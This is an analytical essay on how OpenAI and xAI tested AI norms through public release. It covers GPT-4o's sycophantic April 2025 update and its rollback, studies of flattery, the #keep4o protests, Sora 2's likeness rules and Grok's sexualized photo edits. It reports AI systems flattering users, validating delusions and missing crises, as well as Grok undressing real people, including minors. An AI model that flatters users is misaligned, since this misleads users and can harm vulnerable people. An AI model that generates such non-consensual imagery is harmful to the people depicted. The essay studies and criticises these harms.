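Before launch, users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the updated model, but some of the company's expert testers, who try each new version in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its evaluations before deployment tracked it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

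OpenAI followed the test users' feedback, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and gave a less favorable account. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it when A/B testing showed that users kept coming back. Return visits measure commercial success as well as satisfaction, so if this account is right, OpenAI based its decision to launch the update partly on its own growth.

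OpenAI had also received warnings from outside a month before the update. The Times article, which The Star republished as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), says that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the emails were also enthusiastic, and user ratings would have shown their writers as very satisfied customers.

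People complained loudly after the launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison cited a Reddit post about ChatGPT praising a user's absurd idea, and said that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. A test user normally sees only their own conversations, while people who read such posts could compare many. The public may have recognized the flattery so quickly because they could see ChatGPT giving other users similar compliments, which made the praise look much less sincere.

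*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT users were divided over its flattery. Some thought its feedback had become meaningless, and some lost confidence in their work when they realized that ChatGPT had been flattering them. Others welcomed the validation, and some defended it with principles from psychotherapy.

It is hard to say how much the public complaints mattered. OpenAI attributed the rollback to early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", and thanked everyone who had spoken up. But it had launched the update despite knowing about its testers' doubts. Only the several days of use by the whole public were new, and they were enough to outweigh a favorable A/B test.

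### Experiments on flattery and judgment

User ratings did not discourage flattery, which suggests that people do not simply dislike it. Several controlled studies have since tested whether people prefer sycophantic models and how these models affect them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments, and the version published in Science in 2026 added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants. The researchers first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

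In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 for willingness to repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who got a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got a supportive one.

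Participants still preferred the sycophantic replies, rating their quality 9 to 15% higher and trusting the source more. In the live chats, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions.

The main limitation is that the experiments had no neutral condition. The researchers instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot in the live study to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so the results measure the difference between siding with people and criticizing them, but not how much of that difference comes from flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

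*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot. In a study of 1,099 people, compared with a single conversation with the neutral chatbot, one with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or make them worse at seeing the other side. This suggests that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the criticism. The same team did find a negative effect over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to none, and those with a chatbot talked to it about personal matters every other day for three weeks. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. This is a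 small difference on an exploratory measure, and the people with the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with others.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels and choose which one to keep talking to. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice.

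People's preference for agreeable models seems to have a limit. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. One version had instructions to put accuracy first, two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had neither. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the accurate version still gave the right one 82% of the time, the uninstructed version 60%, and the most sycophantic version only 9%. In the policy discussions, participants rated the accurate version lower than all the others on respect and satisfaction, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the uninstructed one, which was already quite agreeable. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions also changed the model's tone, so people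 may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

These results suggest two reasons why a thumbs-up is a poor guide to norms. First, people may not recognize flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one, so some of them probably thought they were rewarding honesty. This also casts doubt on OpenAI's premise that contact with a system makes people better judges of it. Second, flattery may harm someone other than the user. When a chatbot talks a user out of apologizing, the person who was owed the apology doesn't get to rate the response.

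### Whether the public discovered a norm

The episode is good evidence for part of OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. OpenAI's evaluations, A/B tests and expert reviews failed to stop a harmful change, and public use exposed it in a weekend. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone, because its evaluations "won't catch everything". The company also accepted users' objections and withdrew the update completely, although its test users had liked it.

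But OpenAI already had a written norm against sycophancy. It expanded the Model Spec in February 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quoted the new text, under which the model should be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise". Under the version OpenAI published on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, the model should assume that users' long-term goals include learning and truth-seeking. For example, if a user insists that the Earth is flat, the model should decline to argue further but still not agree. OpenAI acknowledged in May that the Model Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy. The public therefore caught a violation of a rule that the company had already made.

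Before releasing the update to half a billion people, OpenAI could also have predicted that users would reward flattery. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, a study of virtual characters in teaching, cites earlier experiments in which people liked computers that flattered them more than computers that criticized them or gave no feedback.

A defender of norm discovery could reply that most users had never read the Model Spec. Some of them may have realized only in April 2025 that they disliked flattery from software as well as from people. This is discovery in the strict sense, and it has some value. But it did not change the standard OpenAI had already chosen, or settle the harder question of how supportive an assistant can be before support becomes flattery.

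OpenAI answered that question by restoring the previous version. Nobody had asked the public whether that version was acceptable, and there is reason to doubt that it was very candid. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and they built their imagined conflicts from cases where it sided with people whom other humans had judged to be in the wrong. So GPT-4o already told people what they wanted to hear before the update, without causing a comparable scandal. People may have become used to that level of agreement or never noticed it. Either way, the outcry was a response to a sudden jump, and a company that raised the level gradually might have avoided it.

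The rollback was also relatively easy because OpenAI still had the old model and people had used the new one for only a few days. That was too little time to form the kind of attachment that later led users to protest when OpenAI retired GPT-4o itself.

### Personal advice

OpenAI wrote that one of the biggest lessons from the update was "fully recognizing how people have started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice", which it had seen less often just a year earlier. It said that "as AI and society have co-evolved", it had become clear that this use needed great care.

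People's habit of confiding in chatbots is a better argument for early release than the flattery itself, because no laboratory study could have produced it. Designers might have guessed that people would do this, but they could hardly have guessed how many would or how soon. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with AI instead of people, and nearly half of adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from it.

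Still, this discovery was about what people do, not whether an assistant that gives personal advice should be honest. People had answered that question for friends, doctors and counselors long before. OpenAI also did not need the April update to learn that people asked ChatGPT for personal advice, because they had already done so with earlier versions.

The discovery also undermines OpenAI's claim that early releases are safe because the stakes are low. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* that the Times investigation identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital, and three died. The count is not limited to the days when the April update was live, and it does not prove that ChatGPT caused each crisis, but it does mean that the stakes were already very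 high for some users.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two accounts, OpenAI made a long list of promises. It would:

- treat problems of behavior and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its deployment process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction
- take hands-on testing more seriously, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
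- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- let users choose among several default personalities
- explore "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's defaults

OpenAI has since acted on the last promise by surveying people about how its models should behave. Outsiders can also check whether it announces updates and whether users can choose a personality in the settings. The most important commitment is much harder to verify. If OpenAI holds back a model because a few testers feel uneasy about it, the public will know only if the company says so. If it overrules them again, the public may not find out until after the launch.

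Letting users choose a personality could also undermine the other measures, because it lets each person opt out of any shared norm. OpenAI reasoned, correctly, that a single default cannot suit 500 million people. But if most people pick the chatbot that agrees with them, as they did in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy could return because users chose it.

Just after the rollback, experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix, and that seriously addressing it would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Later evidence on OpenAI's progress is mixed. By November 2025, the Times article in The Star said that the company had made its chatbot safer, and asked whether this would hurt its growth. But when Naveed and Fain tested an uninstructed GPT-5.4-mini in 2026, it agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time on questions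 where a neutral model would agree about half the time. They tested the model outside ChatGPT, which has its own system prompt, so ChatGPT's users may see different rates.

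## The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o itself was much harder to withdraw than the April 2025 update. It had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year when OpenAI replaced it, and some users described losing it as a bereavement.

### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 as ChatGPT's new default and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. People began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. The post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, got 10,000 upvotes.

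Three days after the launch, Altman said GPT-4o would come back, and OpenAI soon restored it to paying users as an optional older model. But in September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a conversation on "sensitive and emotional topics", even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users attached to GPT-4o presumably wanted it most for these conversations.

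On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use. Some users called the two weeks' notice a "gut-punch" and planned demonstrations outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco (PiunikaWeb, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

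OpenAI also said it was making no changes to the API "at this time", but four days after the retirement it removed the API version that had tracked the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Wu found in August 2026 that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. A determined user could still use an older GPT-4o through the API, but not the later one that ChatGPT had used.

### What the protesters wrote

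*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), the most detailed study of the August protest, covers 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 381 accounts over nine days. Two researchers read every post and found signs of instrumental dependency, Lai's term for reliance on the model as a tool, in about 13% of them and signs of relational attachment in about 27%. About 6% showed both. One user, who had named their assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

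The 13% overstates how many posts were about work. Lai's codebook also counts "personal relevance", which covers feeling valued and understood by the model, as instrumental dependency. The two researchers agreed that a post was about productivity in only 55 cases, or 3.7% of posts.

Lai also used software to search the posts for phrases about losing the choice of model, and tested whether posts with these phrases were more likely to use language about rights, consent and having a say. Such rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of the others. It appeared in 51.6% of posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these posts. Lai found no clear link between lost choice and the language of grief or betrayal.

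This matters for norm discovery because a claim about rights proposes a norm, while grief over Rui expresses a personal loss. Someone who writes that a company should not take away a tool without asking the people who pay for it and rely on it is proposing a norm that would also protect users who never cared for GPT-4o.

The sample can't measure how many users agreed with either, because people who post under #keep4o mostly already want to keep the model, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Lai cautions that people may dramatize their feelings in public and that the study can't establish whether the loss of choice caused the demands for rights. The word lists were also crude, catching at most about 16% of the posts that human readers thought described a loss of choice.

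People protested differently in Japanese and English. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, most of them from X. He classed 78% of the Japanese posts as expressing emotional attachment, but only 38% of the English ones, which more often contained jokes, insults or criticism of the company. Naito attributes the gap to a more interdependent sense of self in Japan, but this is a guess. He did not measure anyone's sense of self, and the Japanese and English users who posted may have differed in many other ways. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that English-language complaints represent the reaction of ChatGPT's users everywhere.

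Naito also argues that attachment shortens the period in which a company or regulator can still change a system, which is a version of the Collingridge dilemma. OpenAI reversed the withdrawal after three days, which supports this argument. But it retired the model six months later, which suggests that attachment can delay a withdrawal without preventing it, at least when few users are attached.

Wu followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep access to GPT-4o, and 46% asked it to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility. Only about 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini and has not finished checking how reliable the classifications are, so small differences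 between the percentages mean little.

Discontent with GPT-5 also went beyond the hashtag. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) measured the tone of Reddit posts before and after many model releases. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points around the launch of GPT-5, the worst result for any OpenAI release they examined. Users complained about broken writing and coding workflows as well as lost companions. The mood partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mainly because complaints about GPT-5 declined. The recovery could mean that critics were satisfied or that they had stopped posting, and Reddit's users are more technical than the general public.

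### Whether the newer models had lost their empathy

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by running 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as loneliness, panic attacks and self-harm, five times each with three OpenAI models. The average empathy scores out of 10 were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for the reasoning model o4-mini, and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 generation. These scores did not differ significantly.

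GPT-5-mini was, however, better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat less careful about giving advice (9.28 against 9.70). In one script where a 17-year-old discloses self-harm, GPT-4o's average crisis-detection score fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

The study does not show that the protesters were wrong. They complained about GPT-5 and later GPT-5.2, and Keeman and Keeman tested neither. A language model did all the scoring, on a platform run by the first author's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against human clinicians' scores. People who called a model warm may also have meant its tone or humor, which a clinical scale for empathy could easily miss.

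The crisis scores are more troubling for OpenAI's rationale. If they are roughly right, a model can seem understanding while failing to detect that a user is in danger, and that user is badly placed to notice the failure. People who used GPT-4o for a long time would then have learned how it felt to use but not how safe it was.

### What 0.1% measures

Fortune (2026) estimated that GPT-4o had about 100,000 remaining users, though OpenAI's figure of 0.1% makes them look negligible. Fortune based this on an estimate of 100 million daily users, but OpenAI did not specify whether it meant 0.1% of daily users or of some larger group. If it meant weekly users, of whom ChatGPT already had 500 million in April 2025, the number would be at least 500,000.

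The percentage is also a misleading measure of preference, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only to paying users, and most of the people counted could not select it. GPT-4o's share among those who could is 0.1% divided by the share of users who paid. That would be 1% if 10% of users paid, 2% if 5% paid, and 5% if 2% paid. These payment rates are illustrative assumptions, not reported figures. Paying users probably open ChatGPT more often than others, so they would make up a larger share of daily users than of all users, which would lower the result.

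Even if the share was 2%, 49 out of 50 people who could have chosen GPT-4o on a given day did not, and OpenAI was right that most of its customers had moved on. But GPT-4o was no longer the default, so people who didn't care which model they used were counted among those who didn't choose it. The figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o once a week and those who had already left ChatGPT in anger. OpenAI had also made the model less attractive by redirecting some of the conversations its admirers valued most.

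A usage figure is evidence of a descriptive norm about which model people commonly choose. Whether a company should withdraw a model that a small minority relies on heavily is an injunctive question, and the size of the minority doesn't settle it, just as the small number of people who use wheelchair ramps doesn't settle whether buildings should have them.

### Users and families with opposed interests

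Users who were attached to GPT-4o wanted OpenAI to keep it as it was. Far more people used the new default. Many were probably content or indifferent, but nobody seems to have asked whether they minded others keeping the old model.

A third group, made up of families and others, has sued OpenAI. AI Newspaper Today's *The #Keep4o Movement* counts eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly validating style contributed to mental health crises and, in several cases, suicides. These allegations do not establish what caused any of the deaths. The count dates from after the February retirement and may be out of date. It also deserves some caution because the same article says OpenAI ended API access to GPT-4o in February, which does not match OpenAI's announcement or Wu's later check.

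No single version of GPT-4o could have satisfied both the plaintiffs and the protesters. Users praised the model for comforting them without judgment whenever they were low, and the plaintiffs allege that this kind of validation did harm. Some people may have experienced both the comfort and the harm. Paying users could reach OpenAI by threatening to cancel, and protesters could flood Altman with replies on X, where he received 39% of all the replies in Lai's sample. The plaintiffs had to go to court, after the harm they alleged had happened.

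### The case for OpenAI and the case against it

OpenAI can argue that this was iterative deployment working as intended. It made a mistake in August, heard about it, and corrected it within days. It then used the extra six months to learn why people wanted GPT-4o. Some users said they needed time to move creative work to another model, and others said they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI says this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. It retired GPT-4o only after making these changes, and it gave notice. If OpenAI believed GPT-4o was worse at protecting vulnerable people, it also had good reason not to keep the model forever, even though its admirers were loud.

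The protesters answer that OpenAI had only postponed its original decision. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accuses the company of breaking public promises about how long the model would last and of failing to give "plenty of notice". They also object to OpenAI's staff mocking them. Wu records one example from November 2025, when a member of the technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" on X and added, "I hope it dies soon." He later deleted the post.

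*#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發* (2026), the #keep4o movement's Chinese translation of the release, lists demands including restored access, a signed public apology and publication of the model's weights. Publishing the weights would let attached users keep GPT-4o permanently, even if a court found that it had contributed to someone's death.

I think the protesters are right that OpenAI made the decision, and OpenAI is right that a protest by some users did not oblige it to keep the model. In August, the protesters showed that users could reject an abrupt removal. By February, OpenAI had decided that it could retire the model if the replacements were ready and usage was low, and it had also chosen the data for judging this. Protesting was the only way users could dispute the 0.1% usage figure.

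The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o helped establish that a company should warn people before it removes a model they rely on. But software developers had worked this out long before. Wu cites research from 2020 recommending that companies announce the removal of an API in advance and point developers to alternatives. The users' attachment was also foreseeable. Lai describes how, when the companion chatbot Replika lost its erotic roleplay features in 2023, many users treated the change as the death of a partner. OpenAI's experience usefully showed that the same could happen with a general assistant, and on a large scale.

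People did not work out how attached a general assistant should let its users become, or whether it should discourage attachment. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. But when it announced GPT-4o's retirement in January, it cited low usage and improved replacements and did not mention emotional reliance. It also promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". A user who had lost a companion could not tell from the announcement whether OpenAI considered the attachment harmful or merely too rare to support, and those reasons call for different replies.

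## Real people's likenesses in Sora 2 and Grok

The users who protested over GPT-4o were OpenAI's customers and could threaten to leave. But when a system makes realistic pictures or videos of people, most of the people it could harm have never used it. This was true of Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI launched in September 2025, and of the photo-editing feature that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its chatbot Grok three months later.

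### OpenAI's image rules of March 2025

OpenAI's older image generators, the DALL·E series, had filters meant to block pictures of public figures. On 25 March 2025 the company added a much better generator to ChatGPT and dropped that rule. Under the new policy, set out in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), ChatGPT would depict adult public figures, though not in erotic, hateful or violent images, and public figures could opt out. Willison, who quoted the policy in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, wondered whether there would be a rush to opt out.

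Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, explained the change that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay on her blog, Reservoir Samples. She wrote that the company was moving from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm. She argued that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, and that broad bans feel safe partly because nobody counts the jokes and ideas they prevent. OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough" to protect, so it let anyone its models could depict join an opt-out list. She expected the rules to change again, and did not consider it a failure to update them in response to feedback, which she called "the point of iterative deployment".

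Jang is right that bans have drawbacks nobody sees, since the old rule blocked satire and history lessons along with abuse. But she weighs users' everyday enjoyment against "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" and considers the person depicted mainly as someone who might opt out. An opt-out list protects people who know that a system can depict them, know that the list exists, and object in time, which a senator's staff can manage. One reader commenting on the essay asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures, but a list of names is presumably little use to them because a stranger can upload their photo.

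### Sora 2's launch rules

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app that turned a typed description into a ten-second video with sound, which users could post to a feed like TikTok's. Within a week the app topped Apple's App Store rankings, although people still needed an invitation to make videos, according to Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025).

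Living people had the most protection. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes a feature, first called a cameo and later a character, that let people upload their own face and voice and decide who could use them. They could see every video that included them and withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI said it would try to block other depictions of public figures. This was stricter than its March rule for still images because, the company said, Sora was more realistic.

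Copyright owners had less protection than living people, because Sora could show their characters unless they opted out, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025). Dead celebrities had the least protection, since users could depict them without anyone's permission.

Altman gave his reasons for releasing Sora 2 in a16z's podcast interview *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. He said it was important to "give society a taste of what's coming", because the world would soon have to deal with video models that could "deepfake anyone". He also expected AI to cause "some really bad stuff", after which society would develop guardrails.

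In *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*, Field (2025) quotes him as telling reporters on 6 October that OpenAI would soon lose its lead in video and that other companies' tools would have none of its safeguards, so it should use the time it had to get people ready. He felt that people paid attention only when OpenAI released its technology, not when it talked about it. He said the only way the company knew to reduce the danger was "to get the world to experience it".

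Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that he wanted to "start to get society comfortable in figuring out the rules of the road". He spoke of normalization and norm discovery as if they were one process, but people who are already comfortable with a technology have less reason to write rules for it. Peebles also said this would lead to a world in which digital copies of people carry out tasks and report back, and he didn't present that as something the public might turn down.

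### How studios, performers and estates changed the rules

Early Sora users made videos of SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform and Pikachu on a grill. On 3 October, three days after the launch, Altman promised in *Sora update #1* to give rights holders control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to refuse any use of a character, and offered to share revenue with those who agreed. He said he had changed the policy after speaking with stakeholders, but did not name them. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, told OpenAI that preventing infringement was the company's job, not the studios'.

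Altman's explanation was that video "felt more different to images than people expected". This may well be true, but Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warned on the day of the launch that OpenAI was exposing itself to lawsuits, and the idea that you ask before using someone's character is much older than the app. TechCrunch's *The Fixer's Dilemma* said of the reversal, "This is not iteration. This is testing how much you can get away with." The Decoder also suspected that OpenAI may have been testing how people would react if it treated infringement as normal. Neither publication proves intent, and Altman's surprise could be genuine. Either way, the app became a hit while showing characters whose owners had not agreed.

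The studios also had characters to license. Altman said some rights holders worried that Sora would not show their characters often enough, and Disney later licensed more than 200 characters to the app for three years, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Reverses Sora AI Copyright Policy After Backlash Over Unauthorized Character Use*. The result was a commercial bargain in which the public had little part.

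Sora's rules already protected the actor Bryan Cranston, but users managed to generate his face and voice anyway, and he told his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October SAG-AFTRA (2025) issued a joint statement with Cranston, OpenAI and the main talent agencies, in which OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations". MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that the company strengthened its guardrails and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints. Cranston and the union got OpenAI to enforce a norm that it had publicly accepted before Sora 2 existed. It had endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed US law against digital replicas of people who have not consented, a year earlier.

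Who may consent on behalf of the dead is much less settled. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) notes that users recreated Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams, among others. In mid-October OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice complained about "demeaning, disjointed" uses of his image. Fortune (2025) reported that the company announced the pause jointly with King's estate. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that estates could ask it to stop.

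A teacher making a film about the civil rights movement should probably not need permission from King's children, but his children should not have to watch strangers make him say degrading things. This was the most likely place for public experience to create a new norm, but less than three weeks after launch, OpenAI and one estate announced another opt-out. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a critique on the University of Miami Law Review's website, objects that releasing first and dealing with permission later leaves the burden on individuals and estates. An estate has to find out about the videos before it can complain, and most dead people have no estate that would be watching for them.

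### What OpenAI learned from willing users

Cameos provide better evidence for norm discovery. Altman had expected people either to make their likeness public or to keep it private. Many wanted something in between, such as letting anyone use their face as long as the video didn't make them say offensive things. On 5 October Peebles announced that users could set conditions in writing, for example by asking Sora to keep them out of videos with political commentary.

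A survey before the launch might have missed this, because people had little reason to think about conditional consent until strangers could make funny videos of them. Altman said a lot of people changed their minds about making their cameos public. They learned from experience what they were willing to accept, and OpenAI changed the product to match. OpenAI's best example of norm discovery came from people who had chosen to upload their faces.

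Users generally wanted fewer restrictions. About a week after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* described them struggling to generate anything at all, including characters in the public domain. Altman said most criticism from users was that Sora was "way too restrictive". OpenAI kept the restrictions anyway, which suggests it does not always follow its users' ratings. But Altman called them a conservative start and said the company would "find ways to allow more over time".

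### Sora's last months

In a November 2025 letter reported by Fortune (2025), the advocacy group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 from the public and accused the company of rushing the release to beat competitors. OpenAI kept the app running, and on 23 March 2026 it relaxed the rules on likeness.

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) introduced a new policy that let users make videos from photos of family and friends if they stated that everyone pictured had consented. At launch, people had to give consent themselves, but now the uploader could vouch for it. OpenAI placed stricter limits on what these videos could show than on videos with cameos. However, it promised people with cameos that they could see every video of themselves, and didn't promise this to people in uploaded photos. OpenAI also reduced visible watermarks from "all outputs" at launch to "many outputs".

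Critics of iterative deployment worry about changes like these, because each is modest and a person in a photo would be unlikely to hear of either. Nobody can say where they would have led, because Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. OpenAI did not explain why in its notice, so the closure is not evidence that the public had rejected the app. The concerns also extended beyond the app, because in October 2025 OpenAI had offered outside developers a preview of the Sora 2 model, apparently without a visible watermark. According to Field, Altman did not give a specific answer when reporters asked how safeguards would work for that preview.

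### Sexualized images from Grok

On 29 December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, got a feature for altering photos with Grok. They could select a picture of a real person and type an instruction such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", according to a wire report carried by LexisNexis. The person in the photo did not have to agree. The Daily Aus reports in *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* that Musk joined in at first, reposting generated images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

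The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over the next 11 days. It used AI to help classify them and found that 12,995, or 65%, were sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in total. The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 sexualized images showed children, which implies that it found about 100 in the sample.

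If the sample was random, the sampling error would be only about 30,000 either way for the total, and the number showing children would be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The definitions matter more, because the CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized and did not examine the original photos, the prompts or whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show adults who edited their own pictures, or people who were already wearing swimsuits. The figure is a good estimate of how much sexualized material Grok produced, but it does not measure how many people were victims.

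A separate analysis by the New York Times found at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. heise online's *Analyses*, which compares the two studies, says the recognizable people included Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris, and a student whose selfie Grok had digitally undressed. Days later, people could still view the student's altered picture on X.

X's first response, on 9 January 2026, was to limit the feature to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could abuse it, but it also made undressing strangers a paid feature. On 14 January X added technical blocks against undressing people, according to an Independent article on Newswav. The company also barred edits that put real people in revealing clothes and blocked the feature in places where it was illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Engadget's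 *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that Grok's separate app reportedly still undressed people in photos after that.

Governments began blocking Grok while xAI was still experimenting. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first, and others followed. *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that some bans ended after xAI introduced safety measures. While a ban lasted, xAI could not overrule it by pointing to usage figures.

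### The EU's ban on intimate imagery

The European Union has since gone further and banned a type of AI system. The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, on 19 November 2025, before Grok's editing feature existed, and did not include a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery. In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member governments, added a ban aimed at "nudifier apps", which undress people in photos, and at child sexual abuse material. Parliament added a similar ban on intimate imagery without consent, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

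Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Ease AI Red Tape* (2026), and the EU published the final law on 24 July. The bans will apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. That is about eleven months after Grok's feature appeared on X.

The order of events suggests that Grok influenced the law but doesn't prove it. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* calls the ban "long-promised", so some support for it presumably existed earlier. The law's scope also suggests Grok's influence. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the ban can cover systems that weren't designed for nudification. Lawmakers worried only about dedicated nudifier apps would have had less reason to include general-purpose systems,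 and people had just used Grok, a general chatbot, to do the same thing on a huge scale.

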